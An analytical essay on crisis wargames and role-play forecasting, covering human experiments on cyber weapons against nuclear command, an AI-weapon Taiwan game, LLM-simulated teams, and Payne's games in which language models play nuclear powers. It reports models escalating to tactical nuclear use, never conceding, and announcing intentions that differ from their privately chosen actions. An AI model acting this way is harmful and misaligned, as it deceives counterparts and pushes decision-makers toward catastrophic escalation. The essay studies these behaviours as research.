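RAND's players might have been slower to blame China if they had known more about the attack, and Intelligence Rising's players might have held back an unsafe AI if the game had had three more rounds. To find out, organisers would have to run each crisis many times with and without the extra information or rounds, keeping everything else the same. Researchers who study nuclear and cyber crises have run such experiments with human teams. Others have given similar decisions to language models, which can play far more games at far lower cost.

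### What random assignment adds

Bartels's alternative-conditions games rely on random assignment. In one, a coin toss decides which groups have a hotline to Beijing, which gives the groups with and without it roughly the same mix of officers, students, hawks and optimists, and of traits nobody recorded. A difference between the two sets of groups is then probably due to either the hotline or chance, and the researchers can calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

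The comparison works best if every team faces the same situation. In free play against a live opponent, one team may be at war by the third turn while another is signing a treaty. Some experimenters therefore leave out the opponent and adjudication, so they can't observe how a rival would respond. Strict rules can still leave a great deal of room for creativity, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* gives chess as an example.

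*Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) discusses games as a research method for political scientists. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) draws on that article to explain why the study used a game instead of a survey. Both methods can produce data on events that almost never happen, but a game also makes a group of people argue for hours over a detailed scenario, as a cabinet would. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer claim only that games "may" have greater external validity for this reason.

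Random assignment shows how a feature of the game affected the people who played. Suppose an AI adviser raises the share of teams that escalate from 10% to 30%. Real ministers might be far more cautious and go from 1% to 3%, so the game would show the correct direction of the effect but not its size. Even the direction could be wrong if ministers know something about such advisers that makes them distrust the advice. An experiment is therefore most useful for forecasting when there is no particular reason to expect officials to react to the changed feature differently from the players.

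### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues wanted to know how cyber weapons aimed at nuclear command systems would affect a crisis. Many scholars feared that a state whose system was vulnerable to attack would launch its missiles early, before it lost the ability to launch them.

The researchers ran the game in 11 places, including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State". In the first scenario, an equally powerful neighbour, "Other State", stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the region. In the second, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote a response plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and each player then filled in a survey. The teams' first plans had no effect on the second scenario.

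Each team played under one of four randomly assigned conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for a time. Some learned that Other State had such a weapon to use against them. For the remaining teams, either both or neither of these were true.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
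|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The feared early launch did not happen. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second only teams with the cyber weapon did. With at most about 29 teams in each situation, the percentages represent roughly six teams in one situation and three in another. If nine of about 55 teams with the weapon used nuclear weapons and none of about 55 without it did, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap in nuclear alerts is weaker evidence, since chance would produce one of that size about 20% of the time.

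The written plans help explain the difference. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on Other State's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on its command system. Players apparently saw a chance to disarm their enemy, and some added air strikes or special forces to make sure. Vulnerable teams were more cautious. One player explained that the team doubted whether its nuclear deterrent was real. But some of these teams responded dangerously, by giving junior commanders permission to launch or proposing to let machines do it, so that a cyberattack on the leadership could not prevent retaliation.

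Schneider and colleagues attribute the aggressive plans to overconfidence. This explanation is only partly convincing, because teams were told that the weapon had a high probability of success, and believing the briefing is not overconfidence. Teams without the weapon provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, a little over 30% of them included a cyberattack on nuclear command in their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested that they could carry one out.

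A real general might know that such tools often fail. The researchers deliberately made the weapon stronger than any they thought likely to exist, so that if it had no effect, they could conclude that weaker ones would have none either. It did have an effect, which leaves open how much a realistic weapon would matter.

The result still supports one interpretation of RAND's Cyber Surprise games, in which American players wanted to use their secret access to Chinese networks before they lost it. RAND had no groups without such access for comparison. In the experiment, teams with access to the rival's systems for an uncertain length of time escalated the most. An AI that gave one state temporary access to another's military networks could create the same temptation.

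Most teams were nevertheless restrained. Only 9% of games in the second scenario included nuclear use, and many players wrote that they would do almost anything to avoid it. One player who argued for using the arsenal reported being "overruled and impeached". A survey of individuals would have recorded that player's support for nuclear use, but the team's plan did not reflect it.

### Low-yield weapons and the question of expertise

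The players in this experiment ranged from students to people with more than 15 years of professional experience. Nuclear and cyber experts made the risky choice to use the cyber weapon, as did people with no such background. Schneider and colleagues leave a detailed comparison of the two groups to later research.

Their design would make that comparison difficult. About 16% of the players (93 people) said they had nuclear expertise. That is fewer than one per team across 115 teams, and each decision was the team's. A cautious expert might have persuaded four students or been outvoted by them. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning three experts to some teams and none to others.

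*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) uses an experimental game to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, which are designed for particular effects, such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse. Some strategists think these weapons make deterrence more credible, while others fear that leaders will be more willing to use them. The debate had remained theoretical for lack of data.

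The game, called SIGNAL, was part of a project at Sandia National Labs, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The researchers wanted to know how different weapons might affect deterrence and stability, and how to design games in which players face threats of nuclear use.

An experiment on this question needs a very large number of games. Suppose researchers ran 200 games with the tailored weapons and 200 without, and players used nuclear weapons in about half of them. The two groups' rates of nuclear use would have to differ by about ten percentage points for the researchers to be fairly confident that the difference was not due to luck. A real effect of three points would probably go unnoticed, even though a three-point change in the chance of nuclear war would matter a great deal.

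Randomly assigning the weapons in SIGNAL can't show whether experts would have played differently. In lecture slides published by ISODARCO (2024), an international school on disarmament, Reddie lists "elite" and "non-elite" play under sampling. Experts are scarce, so a game that needs hundreds of runs will usually have to include other people. This does little harm if both groups react to a new weapon in the same way, but if they don't, adding more non-experts makes the results more precise without making them more accurate about experts.

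### An AI weapon in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame about AI that 214 experts played in 48 teams. The Hoover Institution's wargaming group recruited the players, who had backgrounds in government, intelligence, the military or academic research. They came from many countries, but the sample leaned towards an American perspective.

The game is set in 2026. Small vessels of China's maritime militia are harassing an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan and have fired on a US helicopter. The teams play deputy cabinet officials who advise the President on whether the carrier group may use a new AI defence system and, if so, whether the AI may fire by itself. The President's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

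The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy in judging threats (70–85% or 95–99%) and its crew's training (basic or thorough). In the second move, the President has used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese militia members. The researchers also randomly varied China's reaction. Beijing either claims control of the sea and air around Taiwan, or it condemns the attack, calls for calm and pulls its vessels back from the carrier group.

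China's reaction affected the teams' choices, but the accuracy of the AI and the training of its crew had no statistically significant effect. The sample is too small to establish the worrying conclusion that experts will give a system the same authority whether it misjudges one threat in twenty or nearly one in three. With 24 teams on each side of the comparison, and an action that about half of them would choose anyway, the two sides would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the result to be significant. Accuracy might have changed the advice of one team in five without producing a significant result.

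The players may also have had a good reason to pay little attention to accuracy. Their top instruction was to protect American lives, their crews were overworked, and, according to the briefing, the autonomous mode performed 25–30% better in combat. Interviews after the game could show which players had weighed the error rate and accepted it, and which hadn't thought about it.

### Language models in the experts' place

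Lamparth and colleagues gave the same briefing to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model simulated all six members of a team, with ages, careers and other traits drawn from data on the human players. For each move, it wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words and then stated the team's choices. The researchers simulated ten teams under each of the eight combinations of conditions, or 80 games for each version of the set-up.

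| | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI weapon affected choices | No | No | No | No |
| Crew training affected choices | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's reaction affected choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from the experts | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
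| Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The models matched the experts best on the questions the experiment was designed to answer. China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while crew training affected only GPT-3.5's. If this agreement held up in other games, models could help researchers decide which features to test on people.

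The 16, 10 and 9 matching actions are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because a match means only that the researchers found no significant difference. If 50% of human teams and 60% of simulated ones would choose an action, samples of 48 and 80 would usually be too small to detect the gap. Surprisingly, the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions.

On the other actions, all three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon select targets while a human decided whether to fire. After the deaths of the Chinese militia members, all three favoured a surge in weapons production more than the experts did. GPT-3.5 was also more inclined to call up reservists, GPT-4 to gather intelligence at home, and GPT-4o to send special forces.

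In the simulated discussions, each participant typically made one short statement, agreed with the others and never returned to the subject. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the models were instructed to make the players disagree. Disagreement is a large part of what a group game is meant to capture, and nobody in such a discussion would have overruled and impeached a head of government.

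The simulated teams' choices also did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths". A simulation that produces similar choices for these two groups is unlikely to capture the much subtler differences between the American and Chinese leaderships, or between one president and the next.

Small changes to the set-up did change the results. Longer discussions produced more aggressive choices. Adding the President's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Human teams always received the priorities, so the games can't show whether adding them would have affected humans similarly.

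The measure of aggression can also count cautious choices as aggressive, which affects the percentages for both people and models. In the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory, while gathering intelligence and "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" counted as aggressive. A team that chose deterrence, intelligence gathering and a phone call to Beijing would have scored as aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

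### Nuclear crises played by models alone

The models in the Taiwan study did not face an opponent. An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), let language models make military and diplomatic decisions independently. Several of the models tended to escalate, and their interactions could lead to arms races. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old and the conflicts were simplified.

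Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
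3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. They saw descriptions of the actions without the numerical scores that ranked them. Both sides moved at the same time. Once a side took nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would make it more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

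Tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out nuclear war, occurred in 95% of the games by Payne's count. The count may be slightly too high, because it includes every action ranked above a tactical strike, and some of those were threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks.

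This 95% and the 9% in Schneider and colleagues' second scenario cover different numbers of decisions, so they don't show how much readier models are than people to use nuclear weapons, if they are at all. A human team made one decision in that scenario, whereas two models made about 31 decisions between them in an average game. If each of 31 independent decisions had a 9% chance of nuclear use, about 95% of games would include it (1 − 0.91³¹). The models' decisions weren't independent, and their early turns were calmer than the human teams' invasion scenario, so this calculation doesn't show that models and people are alike. To compare them, researchers would have to give both the same single decision.

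Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in some 650 decisions. The mildest action the models took was to return forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate or led them to treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

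The rules are a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. There was no peace settlement that both sides could count as a success. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. One described backing down as a trigger for allies to defect, and another stated that survival required "decisive nuclear action". A player trying to win had little reason to concede, much as a team in the last round of Intelligence Rising had little reason to wait, so human players might also have refused to concede.

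GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between games. In scenarios without a deadline, it usually showed restraint and lost every game against the other models. The furthest it typically escalated was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. In scenarios with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won 75% of its games and typically escalated at least as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Several opponents had learned to expect restraint and failed to predict the change.

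Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another, a useful warning for anyone testing AI systems for safety. But the deadline may not have caused the escalation. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including an expected nuclear first strike and a plot to overthrow the government, and a leader might escalate for those reasons even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story. Random assignment could, and it would take little extra work, because researchers would only have to run each story with and without the deadline.

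The choice of model also mattered. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini were threatening cities within 16 turns. Payne takes such contrasts as a challenge to the theory that the balance of power determines how states behave. But the theory is about governments, and models from different companies could play differently even if all governments in the same position behaved alike.

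### Whether machine play is evidence about states

Payne makes a reasonable case for using language models to study crises. Models can play thousands of games, whereas collecting as many human decisions would take decades of history or an enormous budget. They have learned from human writing, including strategists' own books, and they reason about credibility, reputation and windows of opportunity in ways that scholars recognise. Some of their mistakes are also familiar, such as GPT-5.2's tendency to overestimate its opponents' restraint. Payne adds that researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning matches people's and where it doesn't.

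The Taiwan study provides a little of that calibration, and its result on China's reaction is encouraging. But it varies only three features, and most models would probably react to something as obvious as a Chinese claim to the seas around Taiwan. A harder test would use features whose effects experts find hard to predict. Models could also have been trained on the published results of older experiments and might reproduce the findings from memory. To avoid this, researchers would need to record the models' predictions before human teams played, or keep the human results private until the models had finished.

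Running more games with a language model measures its behavior more precisely but does little to show how well it represents a government. Suppose human cabinets would escalate in 30% of crises of a certain kind and a model escalates in 50%. A hundred runs would estimate the model's rate to within about ten percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within about one, but the model's rate would still be 20 points above the human rate. Using several companies' models would show how much the rate varies between them, but they could all be wrong in the same direction because they learned from much of the same writing.

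Payne's defence against another criticism makes this problem look worse. He gave his two fictional leaders very different profiles, one cautious and deliberate, the other unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. He argues that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results, because each model kept its characteristic style whichever side it played. This suggests that the styles belong to the models. But like the results for pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan study, it also suggests that telling a model to be a particular kind of leader has a limited effect. To use these models to predict how Beijing would respond, the assigned role would have to affect decisions more than the choice of model does.

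For now, games between language models are mostly evidence about the models and the rules they play under. They can still help people who design games for humans. If every model refuses to concede under one scoring system but some concede under another, the designers learn that their scoring matters before paying for 40 teams of officials. Surprising results can also suggest experiments. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour is a good reason to test deadlines on human teams, but not to expect a particular government to attack when time runs short.

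The distinction between states and models would become less clear if governments relied on models for advice. Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. If a defence ministry asked a model for options during a crisis, the model's tendency to leave out concessions could affect which options ministers considered, though they would still decide how far to follow its advice. Researchers could measure the model's influence by giving a randomly chosen half of their human teams the same model as an adviser and comparing the two halves' plans.

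## Tests of role-play forecasts against real decisions

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong took real conflicts whose outcomes they knew, disguised them, had people play the parties, and counted how often the players reached the same decision as the real parties. The nuclear and AI-weapon experiments instead compared one group of players with another.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how executives at Contact Energy, an electricity company, played the managers of rival generators in trading simulations to learn how those rivals would behave in a new market. The behaviour in the simulations was so far from what the executives believed that they ignored it. One manager later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". Companies have less reason to report a role-play that misled them, so this anecdote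 can't show how often the method works.

### How a role-play became a forecast

Each player read a sheet describing one role, then a description of the conflict. The players formed groups with one person in each role and improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within about an hour. They then matched their decision to one option on a list of roughly three to six, which Green had pointed out before play began. If a group ran out of time, its members wrote down what they thought it would have decided. Most players were university students with no special knowledge of the dispute.

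Two other groups read the same material and chose from the same list without role-playing. One group, mostly students, used their own judgement. The other consisted of the 21 game theorists who responded out of the 558 Green wrote to.

In the first study, which covered six conflicts, 64% of the role-plays matched the real decision, compared with 37% of the game theorists' forecasts and 28% of the novices'. Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and dropped one in which only one party took part. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

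| Conflict | Random choice | Novices | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek financial support from their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players consider a strike over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants supermarkets to sell its appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to take over another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
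| A steel company's managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike for higher pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people expected this result. Green asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate each method would be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

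The role-players were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If each method were equally likely to be the more accurate one in each conflict, role-play would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing better in all eight. Role-play's general accuracy is much less certain, because the 105 role-plays covered only eight conflicts and accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% across them. If the eight were a random sample of conflicts, the average accuracy for all such conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 79%.

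Green also took the most common decision among the role-plays of each conflict as a single forecast. This forecast was right for seven of the eight conflicts, all but the artists' protest. That is a good reason to run a game ten times instead of once, but repetition helps only when the most common answer is right. Armstrong and Hutcherson (1989), in *Predicting The Outcome of Marketing Negotiations*, had earlier tested role-play on three negotiations. In one, a dispute over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher Wiley, the real parties cancelled the contract, but only 42% of role-plays ended that way.

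Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, draws a different lesson from the royalties case. People using unaided judgement had put the chance of cancellation at only 12%. He argues that a 42% chance was reason enough to take precautions, even though agreement looked more likely, because cancellation would be costly for both sides.

### Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates

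The only conflict in the set between states took place in 1975. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which reduced the flow to Iraq, a dry country that depended almost completely on the river. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and both were massing troops on the border. Iraq threatened to bomb the dam. Saudi Arabia called the two sides together to mediate, and the role-play began at this point, with invented names for the countries.

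Each group's role-play could end in one of three ways: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. In reality Syria released more water, so a group's forecast counted as correct if its Syrian side agreed to do that. Nine of the ten groups forecast correctly.

A role-play could count as a correct forecast even if the players did not arrive at the terms of the real agreement. When Green later asked five people to rate how well each option described what had happened, most of them gave no option full marks. One pointed out that the correct option left out how the water would be released. Another objected that it implied enough water would be released, which the real agreement had not said. The role-plays therefore correctly forecast that the crisis would end peacefully, but the scores don't show whether they anticipated the terms.

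Chance is also an easy benchmark to beat here. A random choice would be right a third of the time, but two of the three options were acts of war, so a forecaster who knew only that most border crises stop short of war would have picked the third. Six of the eight game theorists chose it, as did about half of the novices. If the role-players and the game theorists were equally good, the role-players would still outscore them by at least the observed margin about 40% of the time. Role-play did better than the experts across the whole set of conflicts, but the one case that resembles an international crisis provides little evidence that either is better.

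### Imagining the other side

Expert knowledge of conflicts did not help much either. In a later study described in Innovations Report's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, Green and Armstrong asked experts and undergraduates to forecast decisions in real crises. The experts forecast 32% of the decisions correctly and the undergraduates 29%, compared with 28% expected from guessing.

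Advisers often tell negotiators to consider the other side's perspective. Green and Armstrong tested this advice in *Role Thinking* (2011), using nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the second-year students 33%. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

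Players in RAND's Day After exercises can only imagine Beijing's response. Their task is much closer to the naval students' than to the role-players', so on this evidence their predictions may be barely better than guessing.

One explanation is that a conflict's outcome depends on exchanges that nobody can work out in advance. A union makes a demand, the managers take offence, a mediator suggests something neither side had considered, and the strike ends on terms that none of them would have predicted. Armstrong's broader hypothesis is that forecasts improve as the method becomes more like the real situation. However, people who act out a conflict also work in groups, take only one side each, and spend longer on it than people who only think about it. Researchers can't tell whether the opponent's replies improve the forecasts unless they randomly assign people to versions that differ in only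 one of these respects.

### Objections and replies

Erev, Roth and colleagues (2002), in *Predictive value and the usefulness of game theoretic models*, and Paul Goodwin, in a separate comment, questioned the first study's choice of conflicts and suggested that game theorists might do better on other types. In response, Green looked for types of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as disputes over a shared resource, and added three conflicts of those types. The game theorists scored 39% on the new conflicts, up from 26% on the five earlier ones, but the role-players scored 63%.

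That answers the objection, though with evidence from only three conflicts. It does not show that formal models forecast badly, because Green found no evidence that the game theorists had built any. In the first study, they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Several other game theorists, who declined to take part, told Green that game theory was not meant for predicting real behaviour. RAND's equations for the AGI race have not yet been tested against real decisions.

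Researchers may also have picked conflicts that were interesting because they ended unexpectedly, which would make ordinary judgement look worse than it is. Armstrong and Green both checked whether role-play had a larger advantage in the harder conflicts, and it did not. Role-play forecasts had 49% fewer errors than the game theorists' forecasts in the four conflicts the game theorists found easiest, and 45% fewer in the four they found hardest.

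This check can't fully settle the matter, because all eight conflicts could be unusual. In three of them, the novices did far worse than random choice, which suggests that few people would expect those outcomes. The Dutch government gave in to the artists, the football players struck for most of the season, and the supermarkets made a long-term commitment to sell the appliances. Role-play beat the novices by an average of 44 percentage points in these three conflicts and 23 points in the other five. The two groups differ less in the share of the novices' errors that role-play removed (49% in the three and 41% in the five), so role-play's advantage is probably real, but it might be smaller in a sample of ordinary disputes with ordinary endings.

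Students played union leaders and dictators in these tests, and Armstrong argues that this put role-play at a disadvantage, since some may not have taken the exercise seriously. Green has a little direct evidence on whether the choice of participants matters. For two runs of the nurses' dispute, he recruited people with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Both groups bargained for an hour and a half without agreeing, but when they said what settlement they thought would have followed, both were right. In the steel dispute, eight groups gave the matching roles to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those groups were right, compared with five of the other nine.

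These comparisons are too small to show that experience is unimportant. They also concern workplaces, where students can draw on films, news and summer jobs to play a nurse or a manager. Few students or American officials have comparable material for playing a member of the Chinese leadership.

The lists of options are a more serious problem. Green acknowledges that the lists for six of the eight conflicts were written after the outcome was known. The real decision was therefore always among the options, and the players knew what the options were. He tried to allow for near misses by having the five raters score each option's usefulness from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1. Role-play's lead therefore doesn't depend on counting only exact matches, but these scores can't show how often players would have found the real decision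 without a list.

In more than twenty years, no independent team appears to have published a similar comparison, and the later studies came from Green and Armstrong themselves. Armstrong supplied the role-plays for four of the six conflicts in the first study and wrote a favourable commentary on it. During the review, he had also told Green that the journal would publish the paper if Green answered reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably. Armstrong reports this openly, and he accepts that researchers with a hypothesis might influence their participants without meaning to. He suggested that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the work.

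### From pay disputes to AI crises

Green chose conflicts in which a few decision-makers had a lot at stake, and an AI crisis between two governments would fit that description. His results are most relevant to games in which players represent both governments and the question is narrow, such as whether Beijing would accept inspections of its data centres in return for chips. If ten pairs of teams negotiated over that offer and eight of the teams playing China refused it, the result would deserve more attention than a panel's opinion about what Beijing would do.

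Players in Green's conflicts knew who their opponents were and what they had to decide, which is not true of many AI exercises. In RAND's exercise about an attack on Los Angeles, players mostly argued about who the opponent was. A cabinet facing runaway AI would first have to work out whether the problem called for a military threat, a shutdown or a phone call, and it might choose an option that no exercise designer had listed.

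In Green's conflicts, the decision was the outcome. If the Syrian side released the water, the game ended without dice or a facilitator's ruling. Intelligence Rising uses both dice and facilitator rulings, over several rounds. A method that is good at forecasting one decision can still be very poor at forecasting a whole history. Even if role-players matched each real decision 62% of the time, and each match were independent of the others, they would get five decisions in a row right only about 9% of the time (0.62⁵).

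The conflict that Green later dropped is the most similar to a Day After exercise. Players acted as the board of a drug company in a conflict with its customers, and nobody represented the customers or the regulator. About 76% of the 83 role-plays matched the real board's decision, compared with 34% of novices' judgements and 84% of game theorists' forecasts. A one-sided game can evidently forecast a decision that doesn't depend much on the other side's reply. That might apply to a cabinet deciding whether to isolate its own data centres, but it applies much less to one deciding whether to send ships towards Taiwan.

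Green's players also worked from descriptions of real disputes by informed observers, who in most cases could know which details had mattered. The designer of an AI scenario has to invent the details, and if no real crisis ever resembles the scenario, nobody will be able to score the players' decisions.

Researchers could avoid this problem by role-playing disputes over AI that governments have not yet settled, such as whether a country will relax a particular export rule by a given date. Green called for more work on unresolved conflicts. The organisers would write the options in advance, including "something else", and publish the role-players' decisions and a panel of experts' forecasts before the governments acted. Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description. Twenty such disputes over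 AI would more than double the number of conflicts behind the present evidence.

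## Cold War crisis games and later government decisions

The US government's Cold War games put officials in roles close to their own jobs, sometimes months before they faced the same choice in reality. Green's students, who played parties such as Iraq or a nurses' union, had no part in the real decisions. One of the best-known government games is SIGMA, a series about Southeast Asia that the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran from 1962 to 1967.

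In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were debating whether to bomb North Vietnam. Walt Rostow, who led the State Department's planning council, argued that the North would call off the communist Viet Cong insurgency in South Vietnam to save its industry from American bombs. Two SIGMA games that year tried out his idea.

### Two rehearsals of a bombing campaign

The first game, SIGMA I-64, took four days in April. The catalogue entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists two moves and three teams of about 15 players. Blue played the United States, Red played its communist opponents, and Control adjudicated. The players were mostly officers from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, with civilians of similar rank.

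Harold Ford, a CIA officer who took part, describes the outcome in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. Blue bombed the North heavily, but Red put up with the damage and increased its military pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either fight a much larger war against the North, which might bring in China, or begin to back down and lose credibility. When senior officials reviewed the game on the last day, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that it had been rigged.

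Ford and a CIA colleague made nearly the opposite complaint to their director, John McCone. They wrote that many people at the game had too readily assumed that bombing would weaken the Viet Cong, whose main sources of strength were in the South. They also thought that the game had underestimated opposition from Congress, the public and other countries, and that Blue had done badly even though both errors favored it.

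SIGMA II-64 followed in September, with players who would help make the real decision. They included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary; and LeMay. This time Control ruled that Blue's aircraft had destroyed every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list. Red avoided a direct fight with American forces. It shelled their airfields, tried to persuade Thailand to loosen its ties with Washington, and leaked to the world's press that the Americans might use nuclear weapons. The game ended in stalemate.

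The government's planning continued as before. In November, Johnson set up a working group to recommend how, not whether, to expand the war. According to Ford's later history, published by the CIA, the group offered three options: reprisal strikes, a "fast squeeze" of sudden, intensive bombing, and a "slow squeeze" of gradually increasing strikes. On 7 February 1965, the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. McGeorge Bundy, who had played in SIGMA II five months earlier, was visiting Saigon and urged immediate retaliation against the North. The government soon began what was essentially the slow squeeze, and on 8 March it landed Marines in South Vietnam.

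### What the games got right and wrong

The Hoover Institution calls the games' forecast chillingly accurate. It was accurate about the main question, but several other details did not come true.

| | The 1964 games | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of bombing the North | The North kept fighting and sent more troops south | The same |
| First large Marine force in South Vietnam | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
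| Mobilisation | The President ordered a partial mobilisation | Johnson did not call up the reserves in 1965 |
| Provisional Viet Cong government | January 1965 | June 1969 |
| War with China | American aircraft struck China, and US troops faced a Chinese division in Laos | No American campaign against China |

The date of the Marine landing is the most striking match but probably the least informative. The staff wrote the deployment into SIGMA II's opening scenario, before play began on 12 April 1965 in the game's calendar, although Ford credits the officer playing the President with sending the Marines. If the staff had picked a random day in the six months after the game, and the Marines were bound to land in that period, the staff would have come within ten days of the real date about 12% of the time. If a scenario contains five dated events, each with an independent 12% chance of matching,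 at least one will match 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵).

Another often-repeated match between game and war is doubtful. H.R. McMaster, whom *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009) quotes at length, writes that the game ended after five years of fighting with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam, close to the real figure for 1968. But he treats the two 1964 games as one, and SIGMA II's calendar appears to have covered only a few weeks in the spring of 1965.

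It is unsurprising that Blue's decisions resembled the real government's, because its opening moves closely followed contingency plans that the government had already written. When officials play themselves and use their own plans, their choices are good evidence of what the government currently intends. RAND's Day After exercises could provide the same kind of evidence if the players know the relevant plans, although there may be no plans for a crisis involving rogue AI.

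Playing Red was a harder test because Americans had to work out how leaders in Hanoi would respond to bombing. They correctly judged that Hanoi would escalate, while senior officials in Washington hoped it would give in. This is good evidence that informed people can play a foreign government well, but much weaker evidence that playing a game helped them do it.

Intelligence analysts had reached the same conclusion without a game. In early 1964, a small interagency group led by Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks studying Rostow's idea. The group concluded that North Vietnam cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about protecting its own factories, and would respond to American escalation by escalating too. It finished its report in March, a few weeks before SIGMA I, in which officers from the same agencies took part. The agreement between the report and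 the game may therefore reflect what these agencies already believed.

The games look better when compared with an official intelligence estimate of October 1964. It judged that the North would probably suspend its military attacks in the South for a while under gradually increasing air attacks. Red's players had done the opposite in both games, and they were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which dissented from the estimate, was also right and did not need a game to reach its view.

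### Why the warning had little effect

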